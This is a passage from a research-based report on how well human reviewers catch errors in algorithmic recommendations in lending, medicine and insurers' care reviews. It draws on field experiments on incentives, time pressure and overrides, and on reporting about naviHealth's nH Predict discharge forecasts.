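The fuller explanation made faulty logic harder to catch. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule may have checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule was sensible. The extra text may also have made the error harder to notice. Participants who saw the fullest explanation were still slightly more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision (76 percent, against 72 percent). Underwriters know more about credit than the public does, so a bank can't infer from the experiment how its own staff would respond, but the results are a good reason to test an explanation before relying on it.

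The results also show that the catch rate in planted tests depends heavily on the kind of error. False data are easy to plant and easy to spot. A bank that planted only false data could record a catch rate above 90 percent without learning whether its staff would question the model's logic.

Small tests are unreliable too. If an underwriter catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 73 percent. Pooled results from tests this small can raise a concern about a team, but individual results can't be used to rank staff. A firm that plants many errors will also probably overestimate the share its staff catch on a normal day. Three in five of the FCA decisions were wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors, but an underwriter who sees one bad recommendation in fifty has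 much less reason to stay alert. Planted files also rarely test the use of soft information, because a planted applicant can't come in for an interview.

### Wrong advice and time pressure in medicine

A hospital can't safely test staff by issuing a false sepsis alert for a real patient, so medical researchers use stored images or simulated wards. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation with 38 intensive care physicians, in sessions of about an hour each. Studies based on images cost less and have produced some of the starkest figures.

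*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
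|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would also lose credibility in most clinics, although the first ten images resemble the first few months with a good system, when staff come to trust it.

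Another radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). If the AI were right nine times in ten, the first pair of figures would imply an average gain of about 11.6 points. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see that gain and might never notice that its staff had become less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, where it needs them to catch the error.

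*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice likewise reduced accuracy below the unaided level. It also says that people defer more when an output is hard to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations, much as the fuller explanations did in the FCA experiment.

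Time pressure seems to make this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured reliance by how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI's estimate is 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the advice has a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the AI's advice significantly more weight under time pressure. When the advice was wrong, their performance dropped by more than the lack of time alone would explain.

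In the same experiment, time pressure markedly lowered participants' overall performance when they worked without AI, and lowered it less when they had AI. If a hospital cuts the time allowed per case, AI may therefore keep average results steady while staff catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and managers may miss the problem. The researchers did not find automation bias to be the main bias, and they acknowledge that their way of simulating time pressure may have affected the results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, also lists time pressure among the things that can make clinicians accept wrong suggestions, but patient safety concerns came up in only 31 of the studies.

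### Reviewing real cases a second time

Firms can also look for errors in real work. In a blind second review, another employee decides a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, and the firm examines the cases where the two employees disagree.

The sample has to include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the model, because these contain all the missed errors. A firm that audits only its overrides will find only the good recommendations that staff rejected. In the two-team example, each team accepted 940 recommendations. A random sample of 100 of these from each team would contain about 5 errors for Team A and 10 for Team B, a difference small enough that chance could obscure it.

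Second reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80 percent of errors but objects to 5 percent of sound recommendations. If this person reviewed all 940 recommendations that Team A accepted, 50 of which were wrong, they would flag 40 of the errors and about 45 sound recommendations. The firm would conclude that Team A had missed about 85 errors instead of 50. It can pay a third person to settle the disputed cases.

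A second reviewer who has only the file doesn't know what the borrower told the first officer in person, so the first officer's best overrides may look like errors. If both reviewers work under the same quota, they may well skip the same documents and agree on the same wrong answer.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Later events only partly show whether staff or the algorithm was right about loans, because no one can observe whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

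| Model recommends | Loan officer | What the bank learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approval | Refuses | Nothing |
| Refusal | Approves | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refusal | Refuses | Nothing |

The bank can't calculate what share of the model's wrong approvals or wrong refusals its officers catch, because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes. When the model wrongly recommends approval, the bank sees a default if the officer agrees, but if the officer refuses the loan, it never learns that the applicant would have defaulted. When the model wrongly recommends refusal, the bank discovers the error only if the officer approves the loan anyway and the customer repays it. An officer who turns down many applicants whom the model would accept may be preventing defaults or turning away good customers, and the repayment records look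 the same in both cases.

Employers have the same difficulty with hiring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, lists the later job performance of the people hired as one outcome to measure for a hiring system, but rejected applicants have no such record. In hospitals, treatment can hide whether an alert was correct. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert by starting treatment and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

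A lender can get some of the missing repayment data by approving a random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repays. This costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't manage, so the share has to stay small.

### Lending and hiring decisions with known outcomes

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre avoided the missing-outcome problem by collecting the outcomes first. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much to repay on an imaginary loan of 100 points. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed, including those nobody later chose.

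They then recruited 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to lend to or to hire for the adding task. Participants could earn more by choosing well. About a third worked without a model. Another third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

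The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Departing from the advice did not improve their results. Bankers without a model chose borrowers who repaid 109 points on average, about the same as choosing at random. Bankers with the fair model averaged 107, and those with the discriminatory model averaged 110. If they had always followed the advice, they would have averaged 115 with the fair model and 120 with the discriminatory one.

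The EU Policy Lab (2024) said in an earlier account of the project that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That much overriding looks more like Team B than vigilance, though a compliance officer who saw it in a bank's records might mistake it for vigilance. The advice still had some influence, not always good. Participants with the discriminatory model were less likely to choose Italians, while those with the fair model still favoured the types of applicant they had said they preferred.

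These results probably understate what a good loan officer can do. Participants saw only each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview rating, and the HR professionals had to guess who would do arithmetic fastest. In workshops held afterwards, participants stressed the importance of interviews, which they could not conduct in the experiment. The results are therefore weak evidence about underwriters who can examine a borrower's accounts, but they do show that experienced staff can disagree often without their disagreements being useful.

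The radiologists made the opposite mistake and followed wrong advice too readily. The tasks differed in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the radiologists first saw the mammography system give ten correct answers in a row, while the bankers and recruiters saw no such demonstration. In workshops, finance professionals said that seeing whether the AI's advice worked out would affect their trust in it. Such feedback should help staff judge a model, but it could also make them less vigilant.

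In the experiment, whether a recommendation was wrong also depended on the standard used. The discriminatory model gave the more profitable advice, so a banker who rejected its choice because it marked down Italians would, on average, have lost money under the study's payment scheme, even though the override may have been right under discrimination law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that human oversight under the EU's AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether a firm's reviewers must accept the model provider's idea of fairness. Standards of fairness can also change over time. A firm has to decide which standard it is using before it can calculate a catch rate, and it may need separate rates for accuracy and unlawful treatment.

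### Time, reasons, appeals and surveys

Some measures are easier to use than planted errors or second reviews, but none of them measures the catch rate directly. The easiest to collect is time per decision. If a claims reviewer signs off a long medical file in a few seconds, she hasn't read it. Less extreme times are hard to interpret, because a file can stay open during lunch and an expert may see a problem at once. Gaudeul and colleagues used time in roughly this limited way, excluding people who finished the experiment in under five minutes or took very long over it, and the professionals who remained still chose badly.

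Reason codes, which staff pick from a list when they override a recommendation, can reveal a pattern such as twenty complaints about the same income field. But people under pressure pick whichever code is quickest or least likely to prompt questions. Firms also tend to ask for reasons only when staff disagree, which makes agreeing easier and leaves no record of why anyone agreed. Belton and colleagues asked participants for a reason after every judgement, whether they had accepted or challenged the decision. A firm could do the same for a random sample of files with little extra work.

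Appeals can reveal errors that staff missed, because the person appealing has a strong interest in finding them. An insurer that reverses many of its denials on appeal has good reason to doubt the reviewers who approved them. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Some patients are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, and borrowers don't appeal against loans they should not have received. There may be few reversals because there were few errors or because few people appealed.

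Anonymous surveys are a poor way to find out how much staff rely on a model. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far participants said they had relied on the AI and the choices they made. Confidence can also be misleading. In the FCA experiment, the groups given more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged the decisions less accurately on average. Surveys are more useful for questions that only employees can answer, such as whether they doubted a recommendation last month and followed it anyway. The answers can't show whether the doubts were justified, but if many employees say yes, the firm has a problem that won't appear in its override log.

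### A boss, a bonus and a career

The people in these experiments had little to lose. In the lending task, following the discriminatory model would have earned a banker about 10 more points on average, worth 43 euro cents. Nobody faced a manager who had bought the model, and overriding it couldn't hurt their appraisal. Laboratory tests mainly measure whether people notice an error and would correct it when doing so won't hurt them, so they can't show how many would stay quiet to protect a bonus or a career.

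The Joint Research Centre interviewed thirteen of the professionals about the experiment and their own work. They generally put their employer's view ahead of challenging its norms. Some said they would follow company policy even if it might be biased. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the project, also reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common that attitude is, and the experiment did not test it, because participants had no employer to please. But the interviews suggest that some reviewers who recognise a discriminatory recommendation would let it through if they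 thought the firm wanted it.

Real stakes could also make people more careful. A radiologist reading scans for a study knows that no patient will suffer from a mistake, and an underwriter may read an application more closely when a real family's mortgage depends on it. Time pressure differs too, since working under a time limit for an hour may affect people differently from trying to meet a quota for months. Catch rates measured in a laboratory may therefore be higher or lower than those in a given workplace.

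A firm can plant errors in both a test session and staff's ordinary work, then compare how many they catch. Suppose a team of claims reviewers catches 60 of 100 planted errors in an anonymous session with no quota or consequences, but only 25 of 100 similar errors in their ordinary queue. The reviewers can recognise most such errors, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap. They may be rushing, or paying less attention when they don't expect a test, or they may see the errors and think it safer not to object. To measure how much of the gap the quota causes, the firm could lift it for some randomly chosen teams and repeat the test.

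## Sales, volume and quality targets in lending

Lending provides some of the best field evidence on how pay affects whether staff challenge recommendations, because lenders know who approved each loan, how they paid that person and whether the borrower repaid. Pay affects both how many recommendations loan officers challenge and which ones.

Suppose a bank pays a loan officer 100 for each loan she approves. If a model recommends refusing an applicant, she earns 100 by overriding it and nothing by agreeing, so she has an incentive to override it even when she thinks it is right. If the model recommends approval, overriding it costs her 100, however reckless the loan looks.

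Suppose the bank also deducts 1,000 from her pay if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, she earns an average of 100 − 1,000 × *p* per approval, so she gains from approving only when *p* is below 10 percent.

| Default risk, in the officer's view | Value to her of approving, bonus only | Value to her of approving, bonus and deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +100 | +80 |
| 8% | +100 | +20 |
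| 15% | +100 | −50 |
| 30% | +100 | −200 |

The deduction also gives her a reason to contest approvals. If the model recommends lending to someone she thinks has a 15 percent chance of defaulting, she is on average 50 better off refusing. She might override the model as often as before, but in some cases she would now be refusing loans it recommended instead of approving loans it advised against.

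Suppose a bank earns 600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,400 on a default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 10 percent. If a loan officer earns a bonus of 100 per loan, deducting 1,000 from her pay for each default makes 10 percent the highest risk she would accept too. A deduction of 4,000 would be too large, because it would lower her limit to 2.5 percent and she would let the model refuse many profitable customers. A deduction can also come too late to deter her fully. She gets the bonus this month, but the default may come next year, after she has changed jobs. If she thinks the bank has only a 50 percent chance of collecting the 1,000, her limit doubles to 20 percent.

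### Volume pay and overlooked warnings

In 2005 a large US commercial bank tested volume-based pay on about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division. It cut their fixed salaries to 80 percent of the old level and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast they decided. The other officers kept their fixed salaries. Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (2014, revised 2017), using data on more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over 24 months.

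Officers on the new scheme made 31 percent more loans, their loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 percent (a rise from 4 percent to about 5 percent would be that large). The first two increases imply that total lending grew by about half. If large and small loans defaulted equally often, the amount lent to borrowers who later defaulted grew by about 87 percent.

The bank had wanted its officers to find new customers, but the number and quality of applications did not rise. Officers instead approved more of the applications they received, and for larger amounts. On paper, the borrowers' credit quality, internal risk ratings and interest rates were similar to before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had overlooked unfavourable soft information. For example, an officer might once have turned down a shopkeeper who had a good credit score but could not explain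 why he needed the money, whereas under the new scheme turning him down would reduce her bonus.

The researchers reached this conclusion by elimination, because they had no record of what applicants said. The bonus also rewarded speed, so officers may have asked fewer questions rather than ignored the answers. The bank did not choose officers for the pilot at random but included those whose branch used a personnel system inherited from a merger, although the two groups had looked alike in the previous year. Agarwal and Ben-David also describe an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which loan officers in India likewise approved more applications, and ones of lower quality, when their pay rewarded volume.

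Under the American scheme's quality check, officers lost their eligibility for the bonus if reviewers later judged more than 5 percent of their approvals unsatisfactory. Defaults rose anyway, perhaps because reviewers couldn't see any warnings that officers left out of the files.

Paying officers by loan volume also seems to have made defaults harder to predict. External credit scores predicted defaults on loans made by officers on fixed salaries, but not on loans made by officers on the bonus. A more elaborate default model also failed for officers on the bonus. It still worked for loans of ordinary size, but the bonus had pushed many loans beyond the range of amounts in the historical data. The bonus would therefore have made such a model less reliable even for an officer who followed it in good faith.

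### Changing the data instead of the decision

A bank might respond by taking away its officers' discretion, as a major European bank had done for consumer loans. Its system rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) on hard information alone and rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they entered the data themselves and could change an entry and request a new rating. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, along with every rating the officers requested.

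Officers earned a fee for each successful application, and their bonuses could reach 25 percent of salary. Defaults did not affect the bonus. The fee was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so officers had far more reason to get an applicant past the cut-off than to improve the rating further. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

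On 4 May 2009 an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. It received a rating of 12, one notch worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

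Officers may also have had honest reasons to correct data, since a narrow failure is a sensible time to check for mistakes. Berg and colleagues could test this because the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 but left sales targets unchanged. Officers made more scoring attempts for applicants who initially failed, especially those who narrowly failed, and the jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off. If officers had mostly been correcting mistakes, the extra attempts should not have predicted worse loans. But a one-standard-deviation increase in attempts went with a 10 to 15 percent higher default rate, after the researchers allowed for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also higher when officers made the changes quickly, and when they lowered the applicant's recorded costs and debts, which are easier to falsify than income and assets. Experienced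 officers and those who had made few loans in recent months were more likely to try again.

The bank's official systems kept only the final rating, so a manager would have seen no disagreement. The researchers found the earlier attempts in a single risk-management system, which few officers knew about and the bank had rarely used. Of all ratings, including the earlier attempts, 20 percent were worse than the cut-off, compared with 13 percent of final ratings.

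Changing an applicant's recorded debts to get the model's approval does more damage than openly overriding its refusal. After an override, the bank still has the true figures and can learn whether the officer or the model was right. If the officer changes the debts and the borrower defaults, the loan is on record as one the model recommended, so the mistake appears to be the model's.

### How a score changed committees' effort

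BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, introduced a credit score under a different pay scheme. Bonuses for its credit committees rose with the number and size of loans but also with repayment. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had collected the applicant's information, the branch manager, and one or two other specialists. The committee could approve or reject an application, escalate it to a regional manager, or send the officer back for more information. In *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) randomly chose which applications reached the committee with a score.

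Committees given a score spent more time on applications, and the extra effort went mainly into difficult cases. They made more decisions themselves and escalated fewer cases to regional managers, whose basic pay was at least four times a loan officer's. Default rates and loan amounts did not change.

For another randomly chosen group of applications, the committee had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards. About 75 percent of the increase in decisions came at this provisional stage, when the committee had the same information as a committee without scores. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mattered mostly because it let colleagues check the loan officer's private knowledge. An officer who favours an applicant, or is too cautious about one, can less easily slant the facts if colleagues are about to see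 an independent estimate.

The drop in escalation seems to have come from committees doing more of the work themselves rather than from members becoming less willing to disagree. BancaMia's bonus counted every loan issued, whether the committee or the regional manager had approved it, so committee members lost no pay by asking for help. A bonus for decisions made within the branch would have penalised them for it.

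### Giving staff more discretion

Suppliers often let business customers pay later, an arrangement known as trade credit. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that used credit limits recommended by a scoring company, Credit2B. At the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider for raising or lowering each limit. Credit2B told them to use it when they had information about a customer that was not in the model. Until then, employers' controls had limited how far many staff could depart from the recommendation.

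Departures from the recommended limits grew by 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The later payment records and credit scores of customers of suppliers with the slider also improved by more, on average. But the improvement came only from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. The extra discretion made no difference to credit risk for other private firms or public companies, probably because the model had already captured most of what the staff knew about them.

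When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future orders. The model predicted late payment, but the suppliers also cared about sales, so some apparent mistakes may have been deliberate decisions to accept more risk in return for more business. Costello and colleagues could not see how the suppliers paid their credit staff, so they could not tell whether staff were following such a strategy or responding to a sales bonus. The data also end in February 2019, too soon to show how the riskier customers turned out in the long run.

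*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that in car lending, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. The sample was 140,000 randomly assigned applications, according to the paper's 2020 version. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans. According to slides for the paper, human underwriters were especially likely to approve loans just below a critical ratio of loan to car value. These loans had lower interest rates and performed poorly, which suggests that people again made bad decisions near a threshold. The experiment did not test how much people would add by reviewing a machine's recommendations.

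### Overriding an AI in small-business lending

Loan officers at a lender in Zhejiang, China, made its lending decisions until 2020. An AI model then decided alone until mid-2023, when the lender gave the final decision back to officers. A new 24 percent cap on interest rates had limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and it wanted to reach small businesses for which soft information mattered more. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 of the lender's officers approved in 2024.

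The AI uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and in either case suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The lender then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the sales employee who took the application. The officer then makes a decision and records the reasons.

When officers disagreed with the AI about whether to lend, they usually wanted to lend. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans they approved, and the lender told the researchers that officers rarely refused an applicant whom the AI had approved. Officers also set higher credit limits than the AI (161,846 yuan on average, against 126,947), lower interest rates (14.5 percent, against 18.2) and longer loan terms. A bonus for approvals would encourage this pattern, though the AI may simply have been too cautious.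 The override rate is unknown because the lender could not lawfully keep data on applicants it refused, so nobody can count how often officers accepted the AI's recommendation to refuse.

Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. Loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's. But the officers' changes reduced the profit in about 43 percent of cases.

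Officers contributed more to profit when their notes contained soft information, such as an explanation of a lawsuit or a son's willingness to help repay the debt. The difference ranged from 215 to 460 yuan for every 100,000 yuan borrowed, depending on the type of information.

Pressure to approve loans had the opposite effect. The number of approvals was a critical performance measure for the department, and a large screen showed officers each other's progress in real time. The researchers classed an officer as under pressure if she had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had by the same time a week earlier. Officers were under pressure for 41 percent of the loans, and their contribution on these was about 700 yuan lower per 100,000 borrowed. The lender assigned applications at random, so officers who had fallen behind were probably not just receiving worse applicants.

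Officers also did worse by 998 yuan with borrowers from their home province, by 1,465 yuan with borrowers who had loans elsewhere, and by 481 yuan when they asked for documents the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues treat the last two results as evidence of algorithm aversion. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model".

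Asking for a bank statement is weak evidence of aversion, though, because a diligent reviewer might do the same. Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022) found that officers were much worse than a machine-learning model at processing hard information, but used obvious signals in it, such as a large jump in cash flow, to decide where to look for soft information, so an officer may need to see the statement to know what to ask. In Chen and colleagues' data, the effect of requesting documents is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes all the other factors.

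The profit estimates have a more basic weakness, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chance of default would have been the same under the AI's recommendation. Where the AI had advised refusal, they assumed that the lender would have lent the money to someone else, in the amount the AI had suggested, with the same pattern of repayment. The calculation therefore leaves out any gain from the AI avoiding a bad borrower, and it can't show whether officers were right to override the refusals. Most of the variation in the officers' contribution comes from the size of the loans. When the researchers assumed that a higher credit limit would not lead customers to borrow more, many of the effects weakened, but the cost of pressure was still about 400 yuan per 100,000.

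Profit also leaves out much of the harm to borrowers, so an officer's bad override can make money for the lender and still ruin the customer. About one in six loans was more than ten days late at some point, but the lender nearly always recovered the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying.

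### Adding loan quality to the evaluation

Before 1 July 2024, this lender had no formal policy for evaluating its loan officers. They earned a salary and a bonus and had reason to concentrate on the number of loans they approved. On that date, the lender began to give equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. The table shows how much more or less officers contributed in particular circumstances before and after the change, in yuan per 100,000 borrowed.

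| Circumstance | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted the borrower's business prospects | +22 | +466 |
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +204 | +787 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1,569 | −306 |
| Application came from a remote area | −884 | −203 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1,324 | −1,718 |
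| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | −353 | −737 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −1 | −603 |

Officers got more value from soft information after the change, and loans to people from an officer's home province cost the lender much less. The improvement in remote areas matters because officers rarely visited the sales staff there, who could misrepresent applicants. Evaluating officers partly on default rates gives them a reason to question what those staff say.

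But the cost of falling behind rose by more than half. Volume still made up half of an officer's evaluation under the new policy, and officers now had to be careful as well as quick. An officer who was behind in the afternoon could catch up that day by approving more loans, while any defaults would not affect her evaluation until months later. The larger losses at peak hours also suggest that officers found it harder to keep working carefully when the queue was long.

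Chen and colleagues think the policy also made officers rely less on the AI, even where the AI had the advantage. People whose pay depends on the outcome may prefer their own judgement because they bear the consequences of the model's mistakes. If so, a quality target can increase the number of overrides without improving them.

These comparisons have no control group. The lender also separated its loan department from its sales department at about the same time. One executive had previously run both, so the separation alone might have reduced favouritism. The researchers dropped 6,791 loans that were not yet fully due. These probably came disproportionately from late in the year, so the second-half sample may contain too many short-term borrowers. The changes for business prospects and document requests also fall just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The study covers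 one firm and 24 officers, so it is better evidence that a quality target can have mixed effects than of how large those effects will be elsewhere.

Rewarding repayment can also distort what loan officers tell their employer. At a large Chilean microfinance lender, borrowers needed an officer's endorsement to move up to a larger and more flexible loan. The lender paid officers for the size of their portfolios and for repayment, so an officer earned less when a good borrower moved up (Rigol and Roth 2021). In *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microcredit* (2023), Rigol and Roth report an experiment that changed the pay of 243 officers. The officers then endorsed more borrowers, who repaid their larger loans better than those endorsed earlier and whose businesses grew more. The officers had apparently known who the good candidates were and withheld endorsements to protect their own pay.

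### Why selective overrides helped and frequent ones hurt

Tian Lu bases his view that human review works through well-targeted corrections on *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment he ran with Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang. According to his research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, loan evaluators first judged each application on their own, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale.

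The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone. Showing the rationale helped evaluators who had plenty of information, but it reduced the benefit of collaboration for those who had little, perhaps because they had nothing to check the rationale against.

The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors listed for it. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing low debt and years of punctual repayment among its main factors. An evaluator who noticed this had specific evidence that something was wrong. General differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but no better results. Lu told ASU News that showing the rationale made overrides more selective without greatly increasing their number. Evaluators approved more good borrowers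 who would otherwise have been rejected, and risky approvals did not increase significantly.

Frequent overrides made decisions worse because the algorithm was already highly accurate. Once evaluators have dealt with the few cases that contain a clear warning, more and more of the recommendations they override are correct.

| Overrides | Correct | Mistaken | Net change in good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
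| First 40 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Next 100 | 25 | 75 | −50 |
| Next 200 | 20 | 180 | −160 |

An evaluator who stops after 40 overrides gets 20 more decisions right than the algorithm would alone. If she continues to 140, she catches 55 percent of the algorithm's errors instead of 30 percent, but the lender ends up with 30 fewer correct decisions than if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, also found that evaluators needed both extensive information and an explanation to achieve a lower default rate than the machine alone. When they had both, they improved on the machine partly by connecting details that they had first overlooked.

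The information in loan applications may be losing value. Lu's summary describes another experiment, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications while the researchers varied the share written with the help of large language models. When that share was 15 to 30 percent, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not change. At 60 to 75 percent, the applications were too similar for evaluators to learn much from them. Evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, yet approved more borrowers who went on to default. Interviews may therefore become a more important source of soft information, but volume targets discourage officers from spending time on them.

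In a separate microlending experiment, Lu and colleagues told evaluators that they had primary authority over each decision. These evaluators processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, and their decisions were no worse. None of these experiments varied pay. An officer who earns 100 per approved loan may notice a contradiction behind a recommendation to approve or to refuse, but she has a financial reason to act on it only when the model recommends refusal.

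## Targets and time limits in insurers' care reviews

A volume bonus can give a loan officer a reason to override a model, but an adherence target rewards staff for agreeing with it. NaviHealth, which reviews nursing care for US health insurers, set such a target in 2023.

Many older Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, through a private insurer under Medicare Advantage. After a stroke or a broken hip, they may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. The insurer pays for each day there, so it reviews whether the patient needs the care, both before admission (prior authorization) and during the stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, has used naviHealth for these reviews since July 2019. It bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer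 Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, do most of the reviewing. They can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether Medicare covers a patient's care refers the case to a medical director, a physician who makes the decision. UnitedHealth Group reported about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

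### How past stays become a discharge date

NaviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay. *Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of their articles for the medical news outlet STAT, describes a coordinator using it for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator entered his diagnoses and answered questions about his daily life, such as how much help he needed to reach the toilet and whether he could read a newspaper. The software compared him with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and within minutes forecast a stay of 17 days.

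The forecast reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, the Berkeley professor, told Ross and Herman that past stays also depended on whether patients had family to help them and could afford to pay. If many of those patients left early because their money ran out, the forecast will be too short for someone with the same injury. It will also tend to be too short for anyone sicker than the average patient in the comparison group. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, told a Senate investigation about a patient who had a forecast of 13.2 days but still had 16 days of prescribed intravenous medicine left after that. By 2023 naviHealth had published no study of how accurate its forecasts were.

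Several former employees nevertheless told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand what patients would need, though they objected to how managers applied it. One supported using it to get patients home sooner, because most people prefer to be at home and have a lower risk of infection there. A forecast can also give a coordinator time to order equipment or arrange care at home before the patient leaves.

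The forecast of how long a patient will stay also affects when someone reviews the case. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates but remain responsible for the schedule. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth directed coordinators to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast. If a coordinator reviews a patient on day 16 of a 17-day forecast, the discussion starts from the assumption that the patient should leave the next day, and anyone who disagrees has to argue for more days.

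### Objections from naviHealth's own staff

In 2021 naviHealth employees in at least two states noticed that physician reviewers were cutting off payment for patients the employees had marked as not ready to leave. In internal messages that STAT obtained, the employees discussed two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics at the time the algorithm had forecast they could go home. Medicare treats intravenous therapy as a skilled service, so the employees had specific evidence that the forecast was wrong for these patients. Similar contradictions led to useful overrides in Tian Lu's lending experiment.

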